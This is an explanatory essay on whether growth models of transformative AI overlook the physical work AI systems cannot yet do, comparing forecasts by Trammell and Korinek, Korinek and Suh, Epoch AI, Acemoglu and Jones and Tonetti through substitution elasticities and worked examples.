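# Does the economic case for transformative AI ignore the physical interface between AI systems and the world?

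## What is the economic case for transformative AI, and what is its physical interface?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who use the term mean a large and lasting rise in the rate of economic growth. Some economists and AI researchers expect such a rise within a few decades or sooner. Their critics reply that the forecasters mistake skill at thinking for the ability to act. An AI system's answer affects the world only when software, a machine or a person acts on it, and whatever connects the answer to the world is the system's physical interface.

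Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early definition of transformative AI on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one, and listed three ways to qualify. A system could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016 or behind more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the driving technology, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky allowed that a system might qualify while lacking many human abilities. His definition does not require a body, although a system that replaces scientists unaided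 would need some way to run their experiments.

Growth economists prefer a definition they can model mathematically. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reserve the term for AI that lets machines replace workers closely enough to drive growth on their own. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, instead call growth "explosive" when a year's world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. At that pace, the world economy would double in under three years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, estimates that the US has grown roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, a pace at which an economy doubles in 35 years.

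### The case, premise by premise

The argument for growth on that scale has four steps:

1. Output comes from tasks.
2. AI can take over tasks that people now perform.
3. Firms can add machines much faster than a society can add people.
4. If machines performed every task, therefore, growth would accelerate sharply.

A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a socket, that a person or a machine can perform. Economists call the work of people labour, and they call machines, buildings and software capital. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the example of a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking quality, managing stock, and advertising, shipping and selling the phone. Each task goes to labour or to capital, and some could go to either. For example, craft workers, low-skill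 workers, people with computerised equipment, or robots can assemble phones. In this framework, automation means that equipment or software takes over a task that people used to do. A better drill isn't automation, because the worker still does the drilling, only faster. The framework dates back to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that move tasks from labour to capital.

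The clearest account of how AI would take over the tasks is a talk that Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave in May 2026. In his fast-growth scenario, AI agents first automate most programming. Better algorithms and better agents then improve each other until the agents amount to virtual remote workers. Billions of these workers, running a hundred times faster than people, invent new chips, medicines and robots. AI combined with robots automates the physical tasks only after that.

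The third premise depends on a difference between labour and capital. An economy can spend part of this year's output on more capital for next year, but workers take some twenty years to raise. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, labour has been the scarce input since the Industrial Revolution, and its scarcity pushed up wages until living standards in advanced economies were about twenty times higher. AI would end that scarcity. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a developer can train a system once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows, choosing the best performer to copy. They estimate that computing to match one person costs about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price, their model passes the 30% threshold if the economy saves about a fifth of its output, even with no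 technological progress. They acknowledge that the brain estimate is shaky, and a figure ten times higher makes explosive growth look unlikely at the same hardware prices.

When the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because fewer people are free to run it. If machines needed no operators and each made goods worth 1.5 times its own cost every year, an economy that invested a fifth of those goods in more machines would increase its stock of machines by 30% a year (1.5 × 0.2), before wear and tear, and output would grow with it. Growth would be faster still if the machines also did research. One discovery can improve every machine at once, so doubling the machines that produce goods and ideas more than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu obtain this result even after allowing for evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find.

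### Complements and substitutes

The arithmetic assumes that machines perform every task. If they perform only some, the outcome depends on how well the automated tasks can replace the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bricks and mortar, and the scarce one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

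A standard formula, which appears with an added multiplier for technology in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, makes this exact for two inputs:

Y = [aR^ρ + (1−a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of work that people can do remotely, and N is the amount they cannot. The weight a is between 0 and 1, and ρ sets the elasticity. In this example, R and N both start at 1 and a is one half, so output also starts at 1. AI then multiplies R by 100 while N stays the same.

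If the inputs are complements, with σ = 0.5 and so ρ = −1, a hundredfold increase in remote work gives an output of 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. A millionfold increase would add little more, since output can approach 2 but never exceed it. If the inputs are substitutes, with σ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the hundredfold increase gives (5 + 0.5)², or about 30, and output has no ceiling. At σ = 1, the boundary between complements and substitutes, it gives 10.

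The two cases also split income differently. If each kind of work earns what its last unit adds to output, remote work starts with half of all income. Its share falls to about 1% in the example with complements and rises to about 91% in the example with substitutes. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, compares the first outcome to farming, which became far more productive but shrank to 1–2% of the US economy. It compares the second to textiles in industrial Britain, which became a leading industry as productivity grew.

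Economists use the term "weak link" for a necessary task that limits total output because it stays slow or costly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares this to a car whose weaker parts limit its top speed, even though other parts could withstand 300 miles an hour.

### How an AI system acts on the world

Using the formula requires separating cognitive work from physical work. Cognitive work is anything a person could do entirely through a computer from another place, which is close to Epoch AI's definition of remote work. Physical work needs a body, a machine or a person on site, and includes much skilled work, such as classroom teaching.

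An AI system can interact with the world through software, through robots and instruments, or through people. Software is the most direct route. The system writes code, fills in a form or moves money, and a computer-use agent does so in ordinary programs by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Robots and instruments produce movements or measurements. Language models already run robot arms and fly drones, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. When the system works through people, a nurse gives the dose it recommends or an electrician follows its wiring plan, and the work goes no faster than that person can manage.

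Those who make the case for fast growth see no deep barrier between the routes. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, leave bodies aside. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that this does not rule out physical action, since human minds already operate factories, drive cars and steer robots from a distance. The AI Frontiers essay argues more specifically that some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, call for spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. A system that could do every remote job would therefore have the skills to run a machine, although it would still need the machine itself.

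Some work is easy to classify as cognitive or physical. Filing a tax return is cognitive because an accountant in another city can do it, and software can do it from start to finish. Surgery is physical even though it takes a lot of knowledge. A model may read the scan and plan the cut, but a surgeon or a robot has to make it.

Driving looks like a matter of judgement, which a computer could supply, but the result is a moving vehicle, so the car itself is the robot. Jones uses driving as his example of a slow transition, because more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

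Telehealth, or medical consultation by phone or video, shifts the line between in-person and remote work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors switched to it from clinic visits, which let them see patients from anywhere. Epoch AI concedes that the quality of care may have dropped in ways that output statistics missed. The patient also takes on part of the doctor's physical work, such as pressing on a sore abdomen or holding the camera to a rash, and would do the same if a model replaced the doctor.

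Running a laboratory combines cognitive tasks, such as reading papers and analysing data, with physical ones, such as pipetting, tending cell cultures and mending the centrifuge. An AI system could manage the physical work through automated instruments or through technicians who follow its protocol. Counting by task rather than by job can separate the two kinds of work instead of classifying the whole laboratory as one or the other.

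### The objection

Critics of the growth case argue that researchers measure AI on cognitive work, and forecasters then enter the result into their models as labour in general, as if AI could do whatever a worker does. But people also want houses, meals and operations, which text cannot replace. Cognitive and physical work are complements, they say, so making cognitive work abundant raises output only up to a ceiling. Robots could lift that ceiling, but they improve more slowly than language models. The same limit applies to research, where forecasters expect growth to feed on itself, because research also depends on experiments that people or machines have to carry out.

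Arjun Ramani, an economics journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, brought much of this together in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient in 2023. They imagined an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but leaves construction unchanged, they suggested, the economy may only double, which is what the formula gives for σ = 0.5 and equal weights. They applied the same reasoning to research, using the steps of summarising papers and pipetting fluids. They thought it highly unlikely that growth could greatly accelerate "without progress in manipulating the physical world", and they cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle most with things people find easy, such as tying shoelaces. They also suggested that existing AI methods might be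 near their limits. Later progress has made that worry outdated, but the argument about buildings and pipettes does not depend on it.

Ramani and Wang credited the idea to others. The economist William Baumol noted in the 1960s that a lagging sector can hold back a whole economy's growth. Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, applied the point to research and concluded that if some steps of invention cannot be automated, "we get no acceleration at all". Eli Dourado and Matt Yglesias pointed to regulation and complicated physical processes as obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of the US economy.

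Economists who take advanced AI seriously have since made versions of the argument. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, which they took to mean millions of systems that match the best human minds in virtually all cognitive domains. Ben Jones, one of the contributors, found that, under this assumption, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the speed of innovation. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector and treat them as complements. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on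 AI and economics* (2025) makes the argument more cautiously. The evaluation group METR had charted rapid progress mainly on software tasks, and nobody knew whether the trend would extend to acting in the physical world or collecting data from it. Even if robots did improve as fast, building them in large numbers could remain a bottleneck.

By 2026, critics could object to the economic case for transformative AI without doubting AI's intelligence. The economics writer Noah Smith observed in Noahpinion that AI had affected mathematicians before truck drivers. An AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than a decade earlier and daily life looked much the same. Smith quoted the investor Clifford Sosin, who argues that "the limit is contact with reality" because a better reasoner fills the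 gaps between known facts without producing new ones. Smith does not go as far as Sosin. He expects firms to build so many data centres and robots, helped by cheap batteries, that the result amounts to another industrial revolution.

These writers combine two claims that need different evidence. One is that the growth models leave out physical work, which a reader can test by checking what each model counts as AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 worker, for example, consists only of computing. They acknowledge leaving out the cost of robots, put an industrial spot-welding system at around $100,000, and expect that robots could become much cheaper as their use spreads. Jones, however, includes robots in his scenario from the start.

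The other claim is a forecast that physical work will lag, and only evidence about robots, factories and building sites can support or undermine it. The forecast could be right even if the charge is wrong, since a model that includes robots may still mislead about timing if capable robots are decades away. If they arrive soon after the software, leaving them out of a model may matter little. Even a long lag puts a ceiling on output only if σ is below 1, so the objection also depends on how far people will accept a video call in place of a visit.

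## Do the growth models assume that AI can do physical work?

In some growth models of AI, machines eventually do every task, including physical ones like wiring a socket. In others, AI helps only with work done through a computer, and electricians work as before. Results range from about 1% of extra output over ten years to growth of 45% a year, and in some models growth keeps accelerating.

### Models in which machines do everything

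Trammell and Korinek start with a machine that can replace a worker completely. Output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With steady investment, growth settles at a constant rate if A stays the same and gets faster every year if A rises. In the survey's example, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. A machine that builds another machine has to cut metal, fit parts and move materials, so the equation makes sense only if machines can already do physical work.

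Trammell and Korinek openly assume that machines can do physical work. They treat robots as a form of capital and compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. They also describe an economy in which firms could build robots from the start but find them too expensive and buy ordinary equipment instead. As equipment accumulates, workers become scarce and wages rise, until a robot is cheaper than the person it would replace. So if a machine that does all work can be built at any price, rising wages should eventually make it worth buying. This holds even if robots never improve, but the argument doesn't establish when it would happen.

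A longer version of the survey, from 2023, covers two models that represent robots in more detail. Trammell and Korinek write that in one, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that growth would jump from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots became cheap enough to compete with workers. Hanson assumed that capital becomes twice as productive every two years, a pace based on Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips. Motors, joints and batteries may improve more slowly than chips, in which case the jump would come later.

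The other model, by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, deals with who builds the robots. If robot factories always need people, robots raise the ceiling on output but cannot produce lasting growth. Growth sustains itself only if a robot working in a robot factory, with plenty of equipment, adds more than one robot to the factory's output. If that robot does half as much as a person, a person with the same equipment would have to add more than two. Better reasoning helps meet this condition only if it makes robots better at factory work.

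Trammell and Korinek find that if AI automates research but people still have to make things, the effect on growth is ambiguous. With the estimate they use of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, technology grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth. Automating research would raise that to half the rate. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology's growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, far short of an industrial revolution.

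Growth could be much faster for a while. If AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. But people would still have to build the chips, and research might also need data that only real economic activity produces. Trammell and Korinek add that faster research would speed up the arrival of machines that can do everything else, and suggest that once AI can do all computer-based work, it may be able to work out how to automate the rest. They don't estimate how long that would take, and the critics' objection is largely about that step.

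### Models that rank tasks by computation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs into very small tasks and rank them on one scale, the amount of computing a machine needs to do each task. People can do every task, but capital can do only those below a threshold that rises exponentially, like the computing power of chips. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 in the simulations.

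Physical tasks are on the same scale, towards the top. Korinek and Suh give the example of steering a two-legged body over uneven ground, which people do without thinking but which takes a machine a lot of computing. They explain Moravec's paradox in the same way: seeing feels easy because so much of the brain is devoted to it, while a sum that people find hard takes a computer a single operation. On this view, AI will be able to do plumbing if computing keeps growing, but only after it can do many other tasks. Korinek and Suh acknowledge that their baseline model focuses on cognitive tasks, and they provide an extension that treats physical tasks separately.

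Their scenarios differ in how far the scale extends. In the business-as-usual scenario it has no upper end. Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the two AGI scenarios the scale does end, because the human brain has finite computing power, and machines reach the top after either 20 years or five. Growth then settles at 18% a year. The figure comes from a short formula:

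growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, δ is how fast capital wears out, and η is how strongly people want to keep their spending steady over time. Korinek and Suh count robots, power plants and factories as capital alongside computers. If A were only 0.3 in an economy full of robots, the formula would give growth of 8%.

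The gain from automation also depends on the stock of machines. Automating every task only doubles output when an economy has as much capital as labour, but raises it elevenfold when there is ten times as much capital as labour. Growth in Korinek and Suh's model therefore does have to wait for factories and robots, because people must save to build them.

The baseline model leaves out a period when the software is ready but the robots are not. Any unit of capital can do any task below the threshold, and firms can move it freely between tasks. Once machines have enough computing to wire a socket, capital that was doing accounts can switch to wiring immediately. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in an extension where computing equipment suits only certain tasks. That equipment then earns very high returns until firms have built enough of it, which Korinek and Suh say could take a long time.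 Korinek's (2024) summary of the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* emphasises the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress.

In another scenario, closer to what the critics expect, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, perhaps because it takes over cognitive jobs, and a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because firms have too little capital for everyone who needs work. Around the ninth year, the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover.

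Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a similar scale in a simulation that links spending on AI to economic output. Investment buys computing, computing automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. By default, Epoch AI assumes that automation starts to rise once training uses around 10^30.5 operations, adjusted for better algorithms, and that AI can do every economically useful task at 10^36.5. It regards the upper figure as highly uncertain. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations.

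Epoch AI does not specify which tasks come last. It acknowledges that real tasks differ in ways that GATE doesn't capture, such as whether they are manual or cognitive. The 10^36.5 figure comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, so it covers the computing behind human skills but not the cost of a body to use them. Epoch AI also counts only computing in the cost of running an AI worker, even a bricklayer, as Erdil and Besiroglu do for their $15,000 worker. The easiest task, based on software that reads printed characters, takes 10^15 operations a year. The hardest takes 10^24, about 30 times the figure that Epoch AI uses for a human brain.

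GATE includes buildings and other machinery as ordinary capital that works alongside labour, and expanding them quickly is expensive. But it lets AI do physical tasks such as bricklaying without anyone first buying robots. A user who doubts that robots will arrive can cap the share of tasks that AI will ever do at, say, 80%, using an optional setting that Epoch AI designed to represent investors' uncertainty. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on users' assumptions, and that its broad patterns are more reliable than its numbers.

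### Models that count only exposed tasks

Other economists start from the tasks that AI can already help with. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem to add up savings on individual tasks across the economy. The gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on the affected tasks. If AI cut costs by 20% in tasks that made up a tenth of the economy, productivity would rise by 2%.

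Economists call a task "exposed" if AI could do it or speed it up a lot. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Acemoglu took one published estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed and another that 23% of those are worth automating. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%, close to the roughly 5% of tasks that MIT Sloan reports AI could do profitably within ten years. In the working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu put the resulting productivity gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. The GDP gain would be closer to 1%.

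Wiring a socket adds nothing to this total, because AI cannot help with the task and so saves no costs. Acemoglu therefore avoids the mistake that the critics describe, but his estimate also leaves out improvements in robots and any help AI gives in designing them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but omits the most important ways it could matter. The method also becomes less accurate as the gains get larger, because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes.

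The choice of cut-off can also exclude some computer work. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, which builds on Acemoglu's framework, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The job of an electrician who spends an hour a day on quotes and invoices would not count, although AI could write the invoices.

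### Scenarios that stop at 2030

Korinek also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published in September 2026. His co-authors include Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose fast-growth story has robots arriving after virtual workers. In its scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Construction workers, electricians and everyone else work as they did before.

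Each scenario combines the share of tasks that AI can affect, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of workers' tasks by 2030, and firms use it for those tasks 60% of the time. AI then performs 30% of the economy's labour tasks, or almost half of cognitive work, at less than half the former cost. GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. GDP is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario, in which AI performs 12% of labour tasks, and 1.6% higher in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

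Much of the gain comes from extra equipment. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by only about 3%. Most of the rest of the gain comes from firms installing about 14% more capital than they would without AI, much of it computing hardware.

The scenarios treat tasks as complements (σ = 0.5), so the economy needs more physical work as cognitive output grows and gets cheaper. In the extreme scenario, wages in the unaffected occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower. Some cognitive workers move into the unaffected occupations, but switching takes time, and nearly one in five of them is unemployed in 2030.

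Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, and they say this is largely why they stop at 2030. It may be reasonable to assume that robots will take over little new work in four years, but assuming the same over twenty years would be a strong claim, which they don't make.

They also find that faster research adds surprisingly little, because research "remains bottlenecked by physical tasks". This follows from their assumptions that the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, and that this money buys the same mix of cognitive and physical work as any other spending. A 32% rise in GDP therefore raises research spending by 32%. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030, although it would eventually become about 10% larger. Korinek and colleagues call these effects a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some ways research could speed up automation.

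The scenarios include some physical work because of how they group jobs. The cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of US workers, and Korinek and colleagues treat all the work in them as within AI's reach in the long run. But these occupations include nurses, surgeons and schoolteachers, who have to be physically present. The problem is smaller by 2030, because even in the extreme scenario AI affects only 50% of all labour tasks. That still equals about four-fifths of the work in the cognitive occupations, a share that would be hard to reach without including some bedside care or classroom teaching.

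### Where the charge holds

GATE ignores the physical interface by assuming that computing alone is enough to automate manual work. Korinek and Suh's baseline includes the cost of machines but partly ignores the interface by assuming that any machine can do any automated task. Trammell and Korinek avoid the mistake by stating full automation as a condition, but a reader who quotes their growth rates without the condition would make it. Acemoglu and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave physical work to people, apart from the nurses and teachers. Epoch AI's remote-work estimate, Körding and Marinescu's two-sector model and simulations by Jones and the economist Chris Tonetti also allow for work that AI is slow to take over.

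Assumptions about physical work explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. Neither Acemoglu's gain of about 1% nor the 32% in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario involves robots, and the gap between them comes from different assumptions about cognitive work. The extreme scenario's 15% growth in 2030 is close to the 18% that Korinek and Suh get from full automation. But their economy can keep growing at that rate because machines do everything. In the extreme scenario, growth has to slow as AI runs out of cognitive work to take over, unless robots start doing physical work.

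| Model | Does it assume that AI does physical work? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek, full automation | Yes, as a stated condition, with robots as capital | Growth accelerates as machines improve |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Yes, once computing reaches the hardest tasks | Growth of 18% a year after full automation |
| *GATE* | Yes, with no distinction between manual and cognitive tasks | AI can do every task at about 10^36.5 training operations; growth depends on the user's settings |
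| Acemoglu | No, only exposed tasks count | Productivity up by at most 0.66% over ten years, GDP by about 1% |
| Korinek and colleagues | No, except for some on-site work in cognitive occupations | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in 2030 |

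## How much would output rise if AI did all the work that needs only a computer?

The gain depends partly on how much work is cognitive. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman measured this by going through nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each occupation involves, and ruling out those that seemed to need someone there in person. Signs of this included working outdoors every day, dealing with violent people every week and hardly ever using email. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, according to Epoch AI, earned about 46% of all wages.

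Epoch AI counted tasks instead. Matthew Barnett, who wrote its estimate, had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small sample by hand. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote, but they are scattered across many jobs. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in 18%. Barnett suggests that the two studies differ because people accepted lower standards during the pandemic. For example, piano pupils took lessons by video in 2020, but most returned to in-person lessons when they could.

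To estimate the effect on output, economists need to know what share of the economy's income cognitive work earns. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume a third of GDP, which is half of labour's share of about two-thirds. Other measures give similar results. Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages is about 31% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues class 62.4% of workers as cognitive, including nurses and teachers. At average pay, these workers would earn about 37% of GDP if labour receives 60% of GDP. Epoch AI uses its 34% share of remote tasks without adjusting for labour's share of GDP, because its model has no machines or buildings. This treats a remote task as worth the same as any other, although jobs that people can do from home pay more than average.

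### The gain from unlimited cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do all cognitive work in unlimited amounts while everything else in the economy stayed the same. The answer follows from the earlier two-input formula:

Y = [sR^ρ + (1−s)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

As before, R is cognitive work and both inputs start at 1, but N now includes equipment as well as physical work. The weight s is the share of income that cognitive work earns. Now let R grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so R^ρ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. What remains is

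Y = (1−s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at one third, 1/(1−s) is 1.5, and σ determines the power it is raised to. At σ = 0.5 the power is 1, so output rises by 50%. At σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, the power is 3/7 and output rises by about 19% (they report 18%). At σ = 0.75 the power is 3, and output reaches 3.38 times its starting level. The gain falls to zero as σ approaches 0, where the economy must use inputs in fixed proportions, and grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

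A smaller share gives a much smaller gain. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 0.7% at σ = 0.25, 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.75. In his May 2026 talk, Jones gave the rule of thumb that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule works for software at σ = 0.5 but understates the gain for larger shares. At the same σ, unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a third of GDP would raise output by 50%. Automating the last few tasks adds the most output. If machines did 95% of the work, by income, in unlimited amounts, output would be 20 times as high at σ = 0.5 but only about 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3.

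Jones's essay in the Journal of Economic Perspectives also gives a figure of 19%. Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports it as the gain if AI replaced all cognitive labour and so substituted for half of all economic inputs. The formula gives 19% for half of all inputs only if σ is 0.2. If σ is 0.3, replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 35%, and replacing a third would raise it by 19%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, gives σ in the Jones and Tonetti model as 0.2, which would fit the managing editor's wording, but the March 2026 draft of the model uses 0.3. "Half" might instead refer to labour alone, since half of labour income is a third of GDP. The 19% is therefore hard to compare with other estimates unless the share and σ are also given.

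### What displaced workers do next

Epoch AI estimates that the US economy would roughly double even with σ = 0.5, which it regards as pessimistic, compared with the 50% gain from Jones and Tonetti's formula. Both use almost the same share of cognitive work (34% and a third). Most of the difference comes from what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Jones and Tonetti leave everything else unchanged, so those people add nothing to output afterwards, whereas Epoch AI assumes that about half of them take up physical work.

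In an economy of 100 workers, 34 do cognitive work and 66 do physical work. If AI does all the cognitive work and the 34 stay idle, output rises to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level. Physical work is now the only limit, so output rises in proportion to the number of physical workers. If 17 of the 34 move to physical work, the physical workforce grows 26%, to 83, and output reaches 1.9 times its old level. If all 34 move, output reaches 2.3 times its old level, and more than half of that gain comes from people changing jobs.

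Moving displaced workers into physical jobs would also raise Jones and Tonetti's figures. On their assumptions, cognitive work, physical work and capital each earn a third of GDP. If all the displaced workers moved, the physical workforce would double but have no additional equipment. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and by 100% instead of 50% at σ = 0.5.

It is hard to say how many people would move. In US survey data from 2010 to 2019, Korinek and colleagues find that 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work found it in another kind of occupation. The figure was 28% for sales and office workers and 10% for managers and professionals. They expect moving to be harder still when many people are looking at once for jobs that employers haven't created yet. Someone who leaves accounting for bricklaying also needs training and tools, which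 Epoch AI's model leaves out.

On the other hand, not everyone would have to change jobs. Epoch AI found far more remote tasks than fully remote occupations, so people who also do physical work must do much of the cognitive work. A nurse who no longer has to write up notes can see more patients the same day, without retraining or becoming unemployed. That makes Epoch AI's assumption of one half easier to believe than it would be from the job-switching figures alone.

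### When physical work is easy to replace

Epoch AI's other scenario sets σ at 10, so cognitive work can replace physical work almost perfectly. Data centres host tens of billions of digital workers, which multiplies the cognitive workforce by 100 to 1,000, and US output grows more than tenfold. If that took a decade, growth would exceed 25% a year, compared with just over 7% if output only doubled in that time. Barnett considers the tenfold scenario the more likely of the two.

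The table applies Epoch AI's formula to a hundredfold increase in cognitive work, starting from a share of 34%. Each entry is output as a multiple of its starting level.

| σ | No displaced workers move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | 31 | 31 | 32 |

The result changes most between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. A gain of more than tenfold follows almost as firmly from σ = 2 as from σ = 10. What displaced workers do matters a great deal in the top two rows but hardly at all in the bottom two, where the economy can replace physical work so easily that it has little need for more of it.

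Even if σ were 10 for small changes today, it could not stay at 10 while cognitive work increased a thousandfold. If it did, output would rise about 300 times. Under the formula, output would then fall by less than 1% if everyone who did physical work stopped, even though nobody would be growing food or repairing power lines.

### The evidence on substitution

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ is the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020. Barnett argues that output should have collapsed if physical and cognitive work were strong complements. GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, a severe drop but smaller than many economists had predicted. Much of it may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. Barnett also fitted the production formula to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9,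 but warned that the exact number was not reliable.

Most people who started working from home in 2020 kept doing the same work. An accountant who works from home is still doing accounts, so the switch is weak evidence about whether accounting can replace bricklaying. The tasks that moved were the ones easiest to do remotely, while deliveries and hospital care continued in person. Government spending also supported output during those months, and Barnett's fit doesn't account for it.

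Barnett acknowledges another explanation, that σ may be low but the share of work that people can do remotely is very high. Barnett argues that the distinction hardly matters because automation would have a very large effect either way, but it does change the size of that effect. If 60% of work were cognitive and σ were 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by 2.5 if no displaced workers moved to the remaining work, and by about 6 if all of them did. Both gains are large but less than tenfold.

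Epoch AI's second piece of evidence compares skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between 1 and 3. It also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish low estimates, which suggests the true value is nearer 4. But skill is a loose proxy for cognitive work. Surgeons are highly skilled but have to be in the room, and many call-centre workers have no degree but could work from anywhere. The studies also looked at changes in the mix of workers that were much smaller than a hundredfold increase.

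Epoch AI bases its lower limit for the elasticity on food, because other goods, such as housing and refrigerators, are little use to someone who is starving. But people buy better food as they get richer, so spending adjusts to some extent, and economists often set the elasticity between food and other goods at about 0.5. Barnett treats that as the most pessimistic reasonable value. This limit is weakly supported, because its source is a study of inflation policy in developing countries that seems to have chosen its range of 0.34 to 0.6 more by judgement than by measurement.

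Studies of how firms buy from each other often find much lower values. The economist Enghin Atalay estimated in 2017 that the elasticity between the inputs US industries buy is close to zero, meaning they can hardly replace one with another. A bakery that runs out of flour can't make up for it with more packaging. In a widely used 2019 model, the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi set the elasticity at 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries' products, but at just 0.001 between the inputs that firms buy from one another.

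Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. One review of that literature argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti read these figures as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, a firm can shift its spending between tasks or hand some tasks from people to machines. The studies' figures reflect both responses, but σ covers only the first, so σ should be lower.

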